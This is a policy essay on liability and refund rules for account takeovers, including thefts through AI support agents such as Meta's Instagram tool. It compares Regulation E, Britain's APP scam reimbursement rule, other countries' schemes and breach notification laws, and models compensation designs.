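Suppose a thief poses as a customer and gets a bank's AI support agent to send a new password. The thief then logs in and uses the bank's payment app to transfer $8,000 to an accomplice. The customer has not misplaced anything or given anyone any information.

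The transfer is unauthorized because the thief made it without the customer's authority. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers made by the bank or its employees, but that exclusion doesn't apply here because the agent only issued the password. Even if the agent had moved the money itself, the bank would struggle to charge the customer, who owes nothing for a mistaken or fraudulent transfer by bank staff.

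The tier depends on whether the new password was an "accepted" access device. The rule in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lets a bank charge the customer for a transfer made with an access device only if the customer had accepted that device. Acceptance normally means the customer requested and received the device, used it, or received it as a replacement for an earlier one. This customer did none of those things, so the most natural reading is that none of the tiers applies and the bank bears the full $8,000.

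The regulation doesn't mention passwords that a bank gives to a thief, however, so a bank could propose other readings. The bank might argue that the theft involved no access device, in which case only the 60-day deadline matters. Or it might argue that the new password was just a changed version of the customer's own login, which the thief had stolen.

| When the customer reports the theft | Password never accepted | No access device involved | Customer's own login stolen |
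|---|---|---|---|
| Within 60 days of the statement | $0 | $0 | $50 |
| After 60 days, if $3,000 of the $8,000 left after the deadline | $0 | $3,000 | $3,050 |

The last column applies if the thief took the earlier money before the customer found out. If the customer knew about the theft and waited while the thief took more, the $50 could rise to $500.

A customer who reports on time therefore loses at most $50 in this example. A customer who reports late can argue for more time if the thief also changed the contact address, because the statement may have gone to the thief and the bank must extend the deadline when extenuating circumstances caused the delay. The rule also treats the bank as notified once it has good reason to believe an unauthorized transfer has occurred or may occur, so a bank that discovered a flaw in its support agent could hardly blame the affected customers for not reporting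 their losses.

In Britain, the customer would probably owe nothing, because the £35 charge doesn't apply if the customer couldn't have detected the problem before the payment or if the bank's staff or agents caused the loss.

### The bank customer and the Instagram user

The owner of a stolen Instagram account is much worse off than a bank customer. When the customer denies making a transfer, the statute, as published by govinfo, puts the burden of proof on the bank. The customer doesn't have to show that the bank omitted a check or that other banks would have included it. The Instagram user would have to sue, identify a duty that Meta had broken and put a value on the loss.

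The difference strongly affects incentives. In the earlier example of a million recovery requests, a strict identity check kept out 1,800 more thieves than a lenient one. At $8,000 per theft, the strict check would save the bank $14.4 million in refunds, against $396,000 in business lost through lockouts. The bank would choose the strict check, and customers as a group would also gain, because the extra lockouts would cost them about $4 million. The savings come to $14.40 per request, far more than the roughly $3 a clerk costs, so the bank wouldn't replace clerks with an agent that applied the lenient check.

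If the average theft were only $500, the lockouts would cost customers more than the thefts the strict check prevented. The bank would still choose that check, because Regulation E doesn't make it compensate the honest customers it locks out.

### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

Regulation E protects a cardholder whose debit card a thief copies, but it doesn't determine whether the shop or the bank that issued the card bears the loss. Before October 2015, the issuing bank usually paid when someone used a counterfeit card in an American shop. These cards were easy to make because a magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase. A chip produces a new code each time, but it helps only if the bank puts it on the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

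Card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, changed their rules in October 2015 so that if only the bank or only the shop had adopted chip technology, the one without it would bear the loss. If a bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop paid. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the loss stayed with the bank. Fuel stations had until 2021 before the rule applied to them because replacing their pumps was expensive.

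Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip terminals fell by about three-quarters between 2015 and 2018. Some of that fraud probably moved to shops that hadn't upgraded, so the figure overstates the benefit to the whole country. Much also moved online, where a thief needs only the card number. The Federal Reserve estimates that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was also growing, so the switch to chips didn't cause the entire increase.

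Online merchants already bore most losses from fraudulent card purchases, yet online fraud grew. Making a company pay for fraud does little to prevent it if the company has no good way to tell a thief from a customer. In shops, the liability shift came with a technology that solved this problem.

The shift was harder on small merchants. A terminal might cost a few hundred dollars, which a supermarket chain could recover quickly in avoided losses but a florist who saw one counterfeit card every few years might never recover. Shops also couldn't accept chips until a payment company had certified their terminals. A small Florida grocery company sued the card networks in 2016, saying that it had installed chip readers but was still waiting for certification, a delay it couldn't control. In less than five months, banks had charged 88 disputed purchases back to its stores, compared with four in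 the same period a year earlier.

### New York's suit against Citibank

Thieves who break into an online bank account can also send the money by wire, a fast and usually final transfer between banks. For decades, banks have treated wires as outside the EFTA and subject to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law on payments. Courts applying Article 4A look at whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, according to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025). This test is closer to a negligence standard than to Regulation E, which makes refunds nearly automatic.

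New York's attorney general sued Citibank in January 2024, alleging that weak security had cost customers millions of dollars, according to NASCUS's *Banks Say Court’s ‘Novel’ Ruling Upends Wire Transfer Business* (2025). The state argued that the EFTA covers at least part of a wire transfer that a consumer orders online. The act exempts certain transfers between banks. But before Citibank sends money to another bank, someone must tell Citibank to debit the customer's account, and New York treats that instruction as a separate electronic transfer.

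In January 2025, federal judge J. Paul Oetken allowed this claim to proceed in *Opinion and Order*. He held that the exemption covers the movement of funds between banks but not the consumer's payment order, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for bankers, explains. The banks replied that he had upset settled law and exposed them to much higher costs.

Other courts have split. Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers* (2026) reports that federal courts in South Carolina and Colorado followed Oetken, and that the Colorado case involved intrabank transfers that helped a thief commit later fraud. A federal court in California refused to follow him in March 2026. The CFPB had supported New York's reading but moved to withdraw its support after a change of leadership, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Reverses Course, Withdrawing “Unprecedented”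 EFTA Interpretation*.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in September 2025 to hear Citibank's appeal before the case went any further (Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025)). At the hearing on April 6, 2026, the judges seemed responsive to the bank's arguments, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The appeal was still pending on May 4 (Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026)), and Oetken's ruling was still the latest on the substance of the case.

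If the thief in the earlier example had wired the $8,000, a New York victory over Citibank would probably leave the customer with none of the loss. If Citibank wins, the customer could still recover the money under Article 4A by showing that the bank's procedures were unreasonable. Even if the procedures were reasonable, the customer could recover by proving that the information the thief used didn't come from a source the customer controlled. A password issued by the bank's agent should meet that test, but the customer would have to rely mostly on the bank's records to prove where the thief got it.

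Banks reasonably object to extending Regulation E to wires, which can be large and hard to reverse, because a refund rule would make each mistake expensive. But the customer in this example was blameless however the thief sent the money, and it makes little sense for the thief's choice of payment method to determine how hard the victim must work for a refund.

### What made the refund rules workable

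Bank refunds are easy to calculate because a statement shows how much money left the account. Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to value because its price can rise several-fold after the theft, as it did after the SIM swap against Josh Jones, and private messages have no market price.

The party that owes the refund must also be able to pay it. Regulators require banks to hold capital against losses, and a bank can spread the cost of refunds across millions of customers. The grocery company in the chip-card dispute had much less money to cover losses, and a small firm that deploys a support agent could have too little if thieves emptied many customers' accounts at once.

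Transaction records matter too, but British banks had records of every withdrawal and still refused to refund customers. The American rule worked better because the bank had to prove its case with its records or return the money. Having to answer each complaint also gave banks a reason to notice when many customers reported the same problem.

Meta could afford to compensate the Instagram victims, and it had good enough records to count the password resets and estimate how many accounts outsiders had entered. But it had no dollar figure for each victim's loss, like the $8,000 on a bank statement. A law could set a fixed payment for each stolen account, as California does for some data breaches. The payment would be too high for an abandoned account and too low for a shop that depended on its page, but victims wouldn't have to prove what they had lost.

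## Britain's refund rule for payment scams and its extension to platforms

American banks usually owe nothing to a customer who was tricked into sending money to a scammer. Since October 7, 2024, British banks have had to refund most such customers, and the firm that received the stolen money has to pay half of the refund. The British rule is a useful test for account takeovers because many of the firms that now share the cost used to pay nothing.

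### What British payment firms must refund

The rule covers authorized push payment (APP) scams, in which a thief deceives someone into making a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the terms. The victim claims from the firm that sent the payment, which has five business days to refund it, though it can pause this deadline in some circumstances. The sending firm then collects half of the refund from the receiving firm. A victim can claim up to £85,000, and the sending firm may withhold up to £100 of each claim.

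A customer who loses £8,000 can therefore expect at least £7,900, with each firm paying £3,950. A customer who loses £100,000 gets £85,000 unless the bank chooses to pay more.

Firms can refuse to refund customers who are committing fraud themselves or who were grossly negligent, and they can refuse claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. If the customer is vulnerable, they can't use the negligence exception or hold back the £100. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. It doesn't cover international transfers, disputes with genuine sellers, or money that victims first move to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange.

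Under the refund rule, nobody has to show that either firm was careless, so the firms have little to argue about. Clorox and Cognizant, by contrast, were still in court more than three years after the attack.

Many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68 percent of their customers' scam losses and other firms refunded 17 percent, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. Firms that received the scam payments generally paid nothing, whether or not they had signed the code.

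### How much victims get back

Three different refund rates are in circulation.

| Source | Share of losses refunded | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Claims that firms accepted as covered by the rule |
| Frontier Economics, 2025 | 65%, up from 54% before the rule | Confirmed scams on the main transfer network, including many the rule excludes |
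| UK Finance, 2025 | 61% | A wider group that includes business and international payments |

The highest figure, 88 percent, comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms treated 301,500 of them as covered. They paid out £316 million, or about £1,050 per covered claim, and closed 82 percent of claims within five business days. But the firms decide which claims are covered, and the 88 percent excludes claims that fall outside the rule. The 61 percent from UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, is closer to what victims as a group experience.

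Refunds also depend heavily on the victim's bank. Frontier Economics found refund rates from 21 to 94 percent, though some of that spread comes from differences in how firms keep records. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

### Whether the rule reduced fraud

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams on the main network was 21 percent lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. This fall and the higher refund rate together cut victims' unrefunded losses by about 40 percent. The firms paid almost the same total in refunds because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount.

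The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is the difference between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money as a share of their total payments cut that share by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some made no progress. Firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next, so part of this pattern would have appeared without the rule. But firms said in interviews that having to pay refunds had led them to add or speed up controls, such as holding suspicious payments and watching for accounts that collect stolen money.

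UK Finance (2026), however, responded to the evaluation by reporting that scam losses had grown by 19 percent in 2025. It counts scams when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts them when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the rule took effect.

That explanation fits 2026 less well. In the first half of the year, losses rose by 22 percent to £316 million and cases by 25 percent to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69 percent of the cases were purchase scams, in which people typically pay for goods that never arrive and usually notice soon. These victims lost an average of about £690. So the early fall in losses may not have lasted, or thieves may have moved to smaller scams. A firm that holds back £100 of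 each claim pays nothing for scams below that amount, so it has little reason to stop them.

Some fraud also moved to payments the rule does not cover. Personal losses to scams in which victims sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule.

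Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds, so the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If we attribute the whole rise in international scams to the rule, and assume that scams not yet reported also fell, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it and the estimates exclude the distress victims avoided. I draw a more cautious conclusion, that the rule clearly helped victims and its benefits roughly matched its costs in the first year.

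The same evaluation also covered a milder policy, under which the regulator has published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups since October 2023. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals but said they were not a main reason for investing in controls. There was no clear sign that customers left banks with poor results.

### Carelessness, false claims and delayed payments

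Before the rule began, many firms predicted moral hazard, especially if they could refuse refunds only to customers who had been grossly negligent, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023).

The regulator now reports no sign that people have become much less careful, since firms reject only 3 percent of claims for carelessness. This is weak evidence because firms told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, so the low rejection rate may reflect the legal standard more than customers' behaviour. In a survey of more than 1,500 adults, reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, but people rarely describe themselves as careless. A better reason to doubt the prediction that refunds would make people careless is that only 24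 percent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. People can't become careless because of a rule they don't know about, though this reason will weaken as more of them learn about it.

Confirmed false claims are rare, at 0.5 percent of claims by value. A few firms suspect that there are more they can't prove.

Honest customers bear part of the burden when a bank delays or questions a genuine payment. Banks apply the extra checks mainly to riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and use of the transfer network has kept growing. But nobody has measured what the delays cost. The regulator forecast £6 million to £25 million a year, which Frontier Economics didn't include in its totals. Subtracting that from the less favorable estimate would give a result between a loss of £29 million and a gain of £2 million.

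### Small payment firms

The Payment Systems Regulator originally planned to set the cap at £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule began, partly because large claims could endanger the finances of payment firms. It expected the lower cap to cover 99.8 percent of scams in full and 90 percent of the total value of scams.

For most firms in the sample, yearly refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5 percent of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, one of which came to 2.6 percent of revenue. Smaller and growing firms told Frontier Economics that the costs were harder for them to absorb. The evaluation found no clear evidence that firms had left the market, though one year is a short time to look for it.

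### Making platforms and phone companies contribute

British banks complain that they pay for scams that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of cases began on online platforms and 16 percent through phone networks, and each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to do more to stop fraud and possibly to help pay for it. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

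Banks can end up paying when social media accounts are stolen. If a thief takes over an Instagram account in Britain and persuades the owner's friend to transfer £500, the friend's bank and the thief's bank share the cost of refunding the friend. Meta pays nothing, even if its own support tool was used to take over the account.

The European Union is about to make online platforms liable for some scam losses. Its new Payment Services Regulation gives banks 15 business days to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The law firm Linklaters explains that a bank that has paid a refund can claim the money from an online platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

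The European Parliament announced an agreement with the member states in November 2025 (*Payment services deal*). The Council, which represents those states, adopted the text 27 to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14. *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt, 2026) says the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks and platforms probably have until late 2028.

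Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, who bears a phishing loss depends on whether the bank and the phone company met specified duties. The framework covers phishing in which a customer enters login details on a fake website and a thief uses them to take money. If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. If the bank complied but the phone company failed to block scam text messages as required, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. One of the bank's duties would suit account recovery well. After someone activates a new security token on an account, the bank must block high-risk actions for 12 hours, which gives the real owner time to react to a warning.

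Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and allows fines of more than A$50 million. The duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it, and the government chose banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms as the first three. Victims get no automatic refund, but they can seek compensation through an ombudsman or in court from any company that broke its duties, and several companies at fault can share the cost.

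| Scheme | Who pays the victim | Condition | Who else contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending firm | The customer was tricked and not grossly negligent | Receiving firm pays half |
| European Union | Bank | The thief posed as the bank | Platform repays the bank if it was told of the fraud and left it up |
| Singapore | Bank, or else the phone company | That company broke a listed duty | Nobody |
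| Australia | Any company at fault | It broke its duties under the law | Others at fault share the loss |

None of these schemes would do much for the owner of an account stolen through a support agent. They cover only scams in which the thief deceives the victim, whereas here the thief deceives the company or finds that it doesn't check who is asking. These owners have a better claim to compensation than most scam victims, since they didn't make a mistake.

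The EU makes platforms liable only if they ignore a warning, so its rule would also not have covered the Instagram flaw, since Meta says it turned off the tool on the day it discovered the problem. Such a rule gives companies no added reason to test their code before launch or to look for problems nobody has reported.

### Three designs for a takeover rule

No published proposal appears to apply a refund rule to accounts stolen through a support agent. The three designs here are illustrations that each borrow from an existing rule. In all three, the victim claims from the deployer, which can then pursue a supplier that was at fault.

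Suppose thieves take over 20,000 accounts, about as many as in Meta's filing, and cause $20 million of harm. That averages $1,000 per account, the same guess as before, but this time the harm is spread unevenly.

| Type of account | Number | Harm to each owner | Part the owner can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 17,000 | $400 | $0 |
| Small shops and performers | 2,800 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Large business pages | 200 | $24,000 | $20,000 |

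If the deployer must fully compensate owners for proven losses, the owners of personal accounts get nothing, because they lost time and privacy and have no receipts. The deployer pays $6.8 million if half of the small shops and all of the large pages file claims. Half is a realistic rate for the shops, since only about half of British scam victims ask for a refund.

If compensation is a fixed sum, victims don't need receipts to prove their losses. European airlines already owe passengers between €250 and €600 for many long delays and cancellations, whatever the passenger lost. If the deployer has to pay $500 for each stolen account, without waiting for a claim, it pays $10 million in total. The owner of a personal account receives slightly more than they lost. The owner of a large business page receives about 2 percent of their loss and would still have to sue for the rest.

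The last design requires the deployer to restore access within three days and pay $10 per account for each day after that. British broadband companies have a similar scheme for slow repairs, which began in 2019 at £8 a day. A deployer that restored 12,000 accounts on time, 6,000 ten days late and 2,000 sixty days late would owe $1.8 million.

The table uses the earlier model of safeguards, in which the chance of a breach is 40 percent a year and the first $100,000 of spending halves that chance. To keep the comparison simple, it excludes the deployer's own cleanup costs, except for the staff time in the last row.

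| Design | Cost to the deployer | Share of the harm | Spending on safeguards | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | $6.8 million | 34% | $422,000 | 7.7% |
| $500 per account | $10 million | 50% | $532,000 | 6.3% |
| $10 a day, slow repairs | $1.8 million | 9% | $168,000 | 15% |
| $10 a day, fast repairs | $160,000 in staff time | 0.8% | $0 | 40% |

The daily payment gets victims their accounts back quickly but gives the deployer too little reason to prevent breaches. If a clerk who earns $20 an hour needs one hour per account, the deployer can restore on time the 8,000 accounts that would otherwise be late for $160,000, instead of paying their owners $1.8 million. A breach then costs the deployer so little that it spends nothing on preventing the next one.

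The fixed sum gives the strongest incentive of the three, even though it compensates almost every owner by the wrong amount. A deployer decides how much to spend on safeguards based on the total it has to pay, so the sum only has to be about right on average. In the model, most of the benefit of full liability is achieved once the deployer bears half of the harm, so a legislature that sets the sum somewhat too low does little damage.

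The British results give this some support. The firms that received scam money used to pay generally nothing and now pay half of each refund, and those with the worst records improved the most. Many deployers of support agents now pay nothing, as those firms generally did before October 2024. The comparison is limited because payment firms can measure scams in pounds and already employ people to look for them.

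I would prefer to combine the fixed sum with the daily payment and let owners with large proven losses sue for more.

### Staged thefts and the price of an account

Paying $500 for each stolen free account would attract fraud. Someone could open twenty accounts, have an accomplice take them over through the support agent, and collect $10,000. Britain's low rate of false claims is only partly reassuring, because claimants there must have sent real money to someone else's bank account.

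The rule could limit payment to one per person and cover only accounts that had been in regular use for a year. It could also apply only when the deployer's own records show that support gave account access to an email address or phone number not already on the account. An accomplice who just knew the owner's email password would then receive nothing. The remaining fraud would work only if the agent gave accounts to strangers, so the deployer could stop it by fixing the agent.

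For disputed claims, EU law on unauthorized payments offers a model. In October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered the case of a Polish bank customer who had lost about €700 after typing her login details into a fake website. According to the court's *Payment services* (2026), the bank had to refund her at once even if it thought she had been grossly negligent. It could try to recover the money later but would have to prove the negligence. A bank can refuse an immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

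Paying first would spare victims a long argument, but a social media company would find it harder than a bank to recover money from a dishonest user, and would rarely try for a few hundred dollars. A short delay for suspicious claims would therefore make more sense here than for stolen wages or savings.

No single amount would suit every account, so the law would need a few categories based on what the accounts contain. The minimum could be the roughly €100 that Germany's top civil court suggested for loss of control over Facebook data.

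### Lockouts and free support

The daily payment would also discourage needless lockouts if it covered owners whom the recovery check wrongly refused. Once they proved the account was theirs, they would be paid for each day since their first request.

In the earlier example of a million recovery requests, the strict check prevents 1,800 takeovers, which would save the deployer $900,000 at $500 each. It also refuses 79,200 extra owners. If each of them waits two and a half days past the deadline, the lockouts cost the deployer almost $2 million, so the strict check alone is a bad choice.

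The deployer could instead apply the strict check and have a person review everyone it rejects. At six reviews an hour, the 81,000 additional reviews would cost $270,000. This would be the deployer's cheapest option, and a good one for customers too, as long as the reviewers don't approve thieves the check had rejected.

Companies might also respond by ending free support, but a fixed payment would add only a modest cost. It would come to $1 per request with the lenient check, which allows 2,000 takeovers per million requests, and 10 cents with the strict check. A clerk costs more than $3 per request. A large platform that earns $40 a year from each user could easily afford to keep offering free support, and could still use an AI agent to provide it.

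For a small free service, refusing all account recovery may be reasonable. The law could allow this if the service warned users when they signed up and gave them backup codes. Without this exception, the daily payment would force the service to offer a recovery procedure that it can't run safely.

### Deployers that cannot pay

A booking website with 20,000 customers and $2 million in yearly revenue could not survive a $10 million bill. Britain's cap on each claim wouldn't help, because the danger is thousands of small claims at once. Splitting the bill equally with the supplier, as British firms split refunds, would still leave the website owing $5 million.

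Exempting small companies would probably draw account thieves to them, just as British scammers moved toward payments that the rule didn't cover. It would be better to let small deployers avoid the risk. A website's agent that can send a reset link only to the address already on file can't hand an account to a stranger the way Meta's tool did. That restriction costs almost nothing, although customers who have lost their old email address would need help from a person. Suppliers could make it the default setting, and would have good reason to if they had to pay half.

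A harder problem is that the deployer usually holds the only record of which accounts were stolen. If every account in Meta's filing had cost it $500, the company would have had a reason to search its records less thoroughly and leave out doubtful cases. British banks have less control over the count because customers can see that money is missing, whereas someone whose private messages were read for an hour may never know unless the company tells them.

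## Breach notification laws and the case for wider disclosure

A fixed payment for each stolen account would work only if someone besides the deployer could find out how many accounts had been stolen. American law already requires companies to disclose some thefts. California passed the first breach notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. Under these laws, a company that loses control of certain personal data must tell the people affected and, in many states, a regulator.

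Lawmakers expected breach notices to reduce harm in two ways. People who know that a thief has their details can freeze their credit, cancel cards and check their statements. Companies may also take more care, because notices cost money to send and can damage their reputations. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes this second effect as reducing an externality, because a company that has to disclose a breach bears more of the breach's true cost.

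The first effect is weaker for account takeovers, since an owner who can't log in already knows there is a problem. A notice is more useful to an owner who doesn't know that a thief has read their messages. It would also be useful to the friends who wrote those messages, but they usually don't get one.

### What triggers a notice

Whether a state's law requires notice of a breach depends on what kind of data was involved and what happened to it. These laws typically cover a name plus something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or card number. Some states, including California and Nebraska, also cover an email address together with a password that opens an online account.

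The laws differ more on what must happen to the data before a firm must give notice. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) classifies the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia by this trigger.

| Trigger | Number of laws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Someone acquired the data | 33 | California, Nebraska |
| Someone gained access to the data | 14 | Florida, Michigan |
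| Someone misused the data or might do so | 4 | Maine, Hawaii |

Many of these laws also excuse a company from notifying victims if it concludes that harm is unlikely. The victim's home state determines which law applies, so a company with customers in every state has to apply each state's test to the same incident.

An account takeover may not meet any of these definitions. The thief has entered the account, but photographs and private messages aren't on the states' lists of sensitive data. As with claims under California's privacy law, it is also hard to show that the thief acquired the owner's old password or a sensitive document from the owner's messages. Meta notified the states even though it didn't know what data, if any, the thieves had looked at. On the Maine Attorney General's form, the field for the information acquired is blank. Another deployer could read the same laws and decide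 that it didn't have to report.

The GDPR leaves companies less room to decide whether to disclose. It covers any personal data, and its definition of a breach includes unauthorized access as well as loss and alteration. A company must tell its regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If a thief can read someone's private messages, the company would almost always have to tell the regulator and would usually have to tell that person too.

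### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Because states adopted breach notification laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare states with and without one. Their paper, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used FTC identity theft complaints from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent.

In a working version of their paper, Romanosky and colleagues put the fall at 5.7 percent, or about 13,600 fewer complaints a year. Using half-yearly complaint counts from all 50 states, they compared the change in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states that had no law yet. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other fraud complaints and laws on credit freezes. At an average theft of $6,383, the fall would save $86.9 million a year. But businesses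 absorbed most such losses, and the average victim personally lost only $422, so consumers' own savings would be less than $6 million.

The result has some weaknesses. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, although the researchers checked that newspaper coverage didn't explain the change. The complaints also cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. If company breaches cause at most 35 percent of cases, the highest estimate the researchers cite, a 6.1 percent fall in the total means that breach-related theft fell by at least 17 percent. That seems like a large effect for notification letters, since 44 percent of identity theft victims in one survey they cite had ignored them. Stricter laws also did no better than lenient ones.

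The estimate also grew as the researchers added data. An earlier version covering 2002 to 2007 found a fall of only about 2 percent, according to Schneier. The effect was not statistically significant, according to a passage quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*

Vaaler and Greenwood extended the test to 2019. They found a similar fall in identity theft for 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the full 15 years. Nor did they find a fall in the number of breaches or of stolen records. They call these results precise, but the margins of error in Vaaler (2023), *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could*, a set of conference slides, seem too wide for that. The margin for identity theft runs from a fall of 8 percent to a rise of 2.5 percent, which includes the 6.1 percent fall that Romanosky and colleagues reported. The margin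 for the number of breaches runs from a fall of 23 percent to a rise of 21 percent.

Another problem with breach counts, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, is that many breaches enter the statistics only because a law forces companies to disclose them. A law could therefore prevent some breaches while raising the recorded number. Research that compares individual companies rather than states has found fewer breaches after the laws took effect.

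In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) examined the laws' provisions separately. For each state that adopted a provision, he combined other states into an artificial comparison state whose identity theft rate had followed the same path before adoption. The gap that opened between the two rates after adoption is the provision's estimated effect.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
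|---|---|
| Companies must disclose thefts of encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | about −10% |
| Companies must notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The state's first notification law, whatever its terms | −5.6% |
| Individuals can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

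Kesari's results suggest that who receives a notice matters more than how many notices companies send. A regulator can investigate a breach, while most customers can do little about it. However, states often adopt several provisions together, and those that require notice to a regulator may also have more active regulators, so Kesari can't isolate the effect of the notice requirement.

Identity theft is also an imperfect proxy for account takeover. A stolen Instagram username would rarely lead to an identity theft complaint, so these figures may not show whether a law helps account holders.

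### Whether companies and customers reacted

Better evidence on companies' precautions comes from the software that runs their websites. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, collected the version numbers of the web server software used by 213,810 companies. Older versions contain known flaws, and companies that used them were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed its law, companies based there ran software 1.8 to 2.8 percent newer than they otherwise would have, or about ten days newer in one estimate. The comparison probably understates the law's effect, because companies elsewhere with Californian customers also had to obey it, but the improvement still looks small.

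One reason may be that customers rarely punish a company for a breach. In 2014, thieves stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American hardware chain. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used 20 weeks of debit card records from 302 Home Depot stores to compare the 188 within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with the 114 that were farther away. Angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby, but the study found no sign that they did. The sales estimate doesn't rule out a fall of up to 16 percent, but the estimate for store visits makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely.

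Instagram users, whose friends and customers are on the service, have even less choice than Home Depot's shoppers.

### What the Instagram notices told the public

Meta's filings gave the cause of the takeovers, their start and end dates, and the kinds of data thieves could have seen. The total of 20,225 is public because Maine's form includes the number of people affected everywhere. Meta's letter to Nebraska mentions only the 37 users there.

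State archives are often less informative. Vaaler looked for a 2021 breach at Volkswagen's American business and found that only 19 states had searchable archives, several of which didn't mention it. Some of the others had a single line about it, and one sent readers to Maine's website for details.

The Instagram notices left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the support tool:

| Missing information | What it would have shown |
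|---|---|
| Number of attempts, including failures | How much the other safeguards helped |
| Time until owners got back in | How long the harm lasted |
| Losses reported by victims | How much of the cost Meta avoided |
| Earlier complaints or warnings | Whether Meta could have acted sooner |
| Number of legitimate recoveries | How often the tool made this mistake |

The last omission makes the count hard to interpret. If the tool completed a million recoveries in those six weeks, about 2 percent went to the wrong person, which would suggest a dangerous product. If it completed 100 million, the rate was about 0.02 percent, which might be lower than the error rate of human clerks.

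Companies have legal reasons to leave out earlier warnings, because victims could use them to prove negligence. Vaaler describes how Capital One responded to a 2019 breach that affected more than 100 million people. It hired a law firm, which hired the technical investigators, so that the company could argue that the investigators' reports were confidential legal advice. Vaaler proposes limiting the use of such reports as evidence in court. That would encourage openness but could also deprive victims of the records they need most.

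The notices also came late. Meta made its filings on June 5, after press reports had appeared. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* (2026) dates the first report, from TechCrunch, to June 1, and adds that Jane Manchun Wong, one of the victims, said Meta had told users nothing directly until the story was out. Maine's form lists June 19 as the date for notifying users, 19 days after Meta discovered the flaw and 63 days after the first known theft. That is within Maine's limit of 30 days from discovery. Home Depot's customers also learned of their breach from a journalist, Brian Krebs, and apparently so did the company.

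Any breach notice would have arrived too late to stop these thefts, but an automatic message to the old email address, followed by a short wait before a new address took effect, might have stopped them.

### Which reporting rules would cover a support agent

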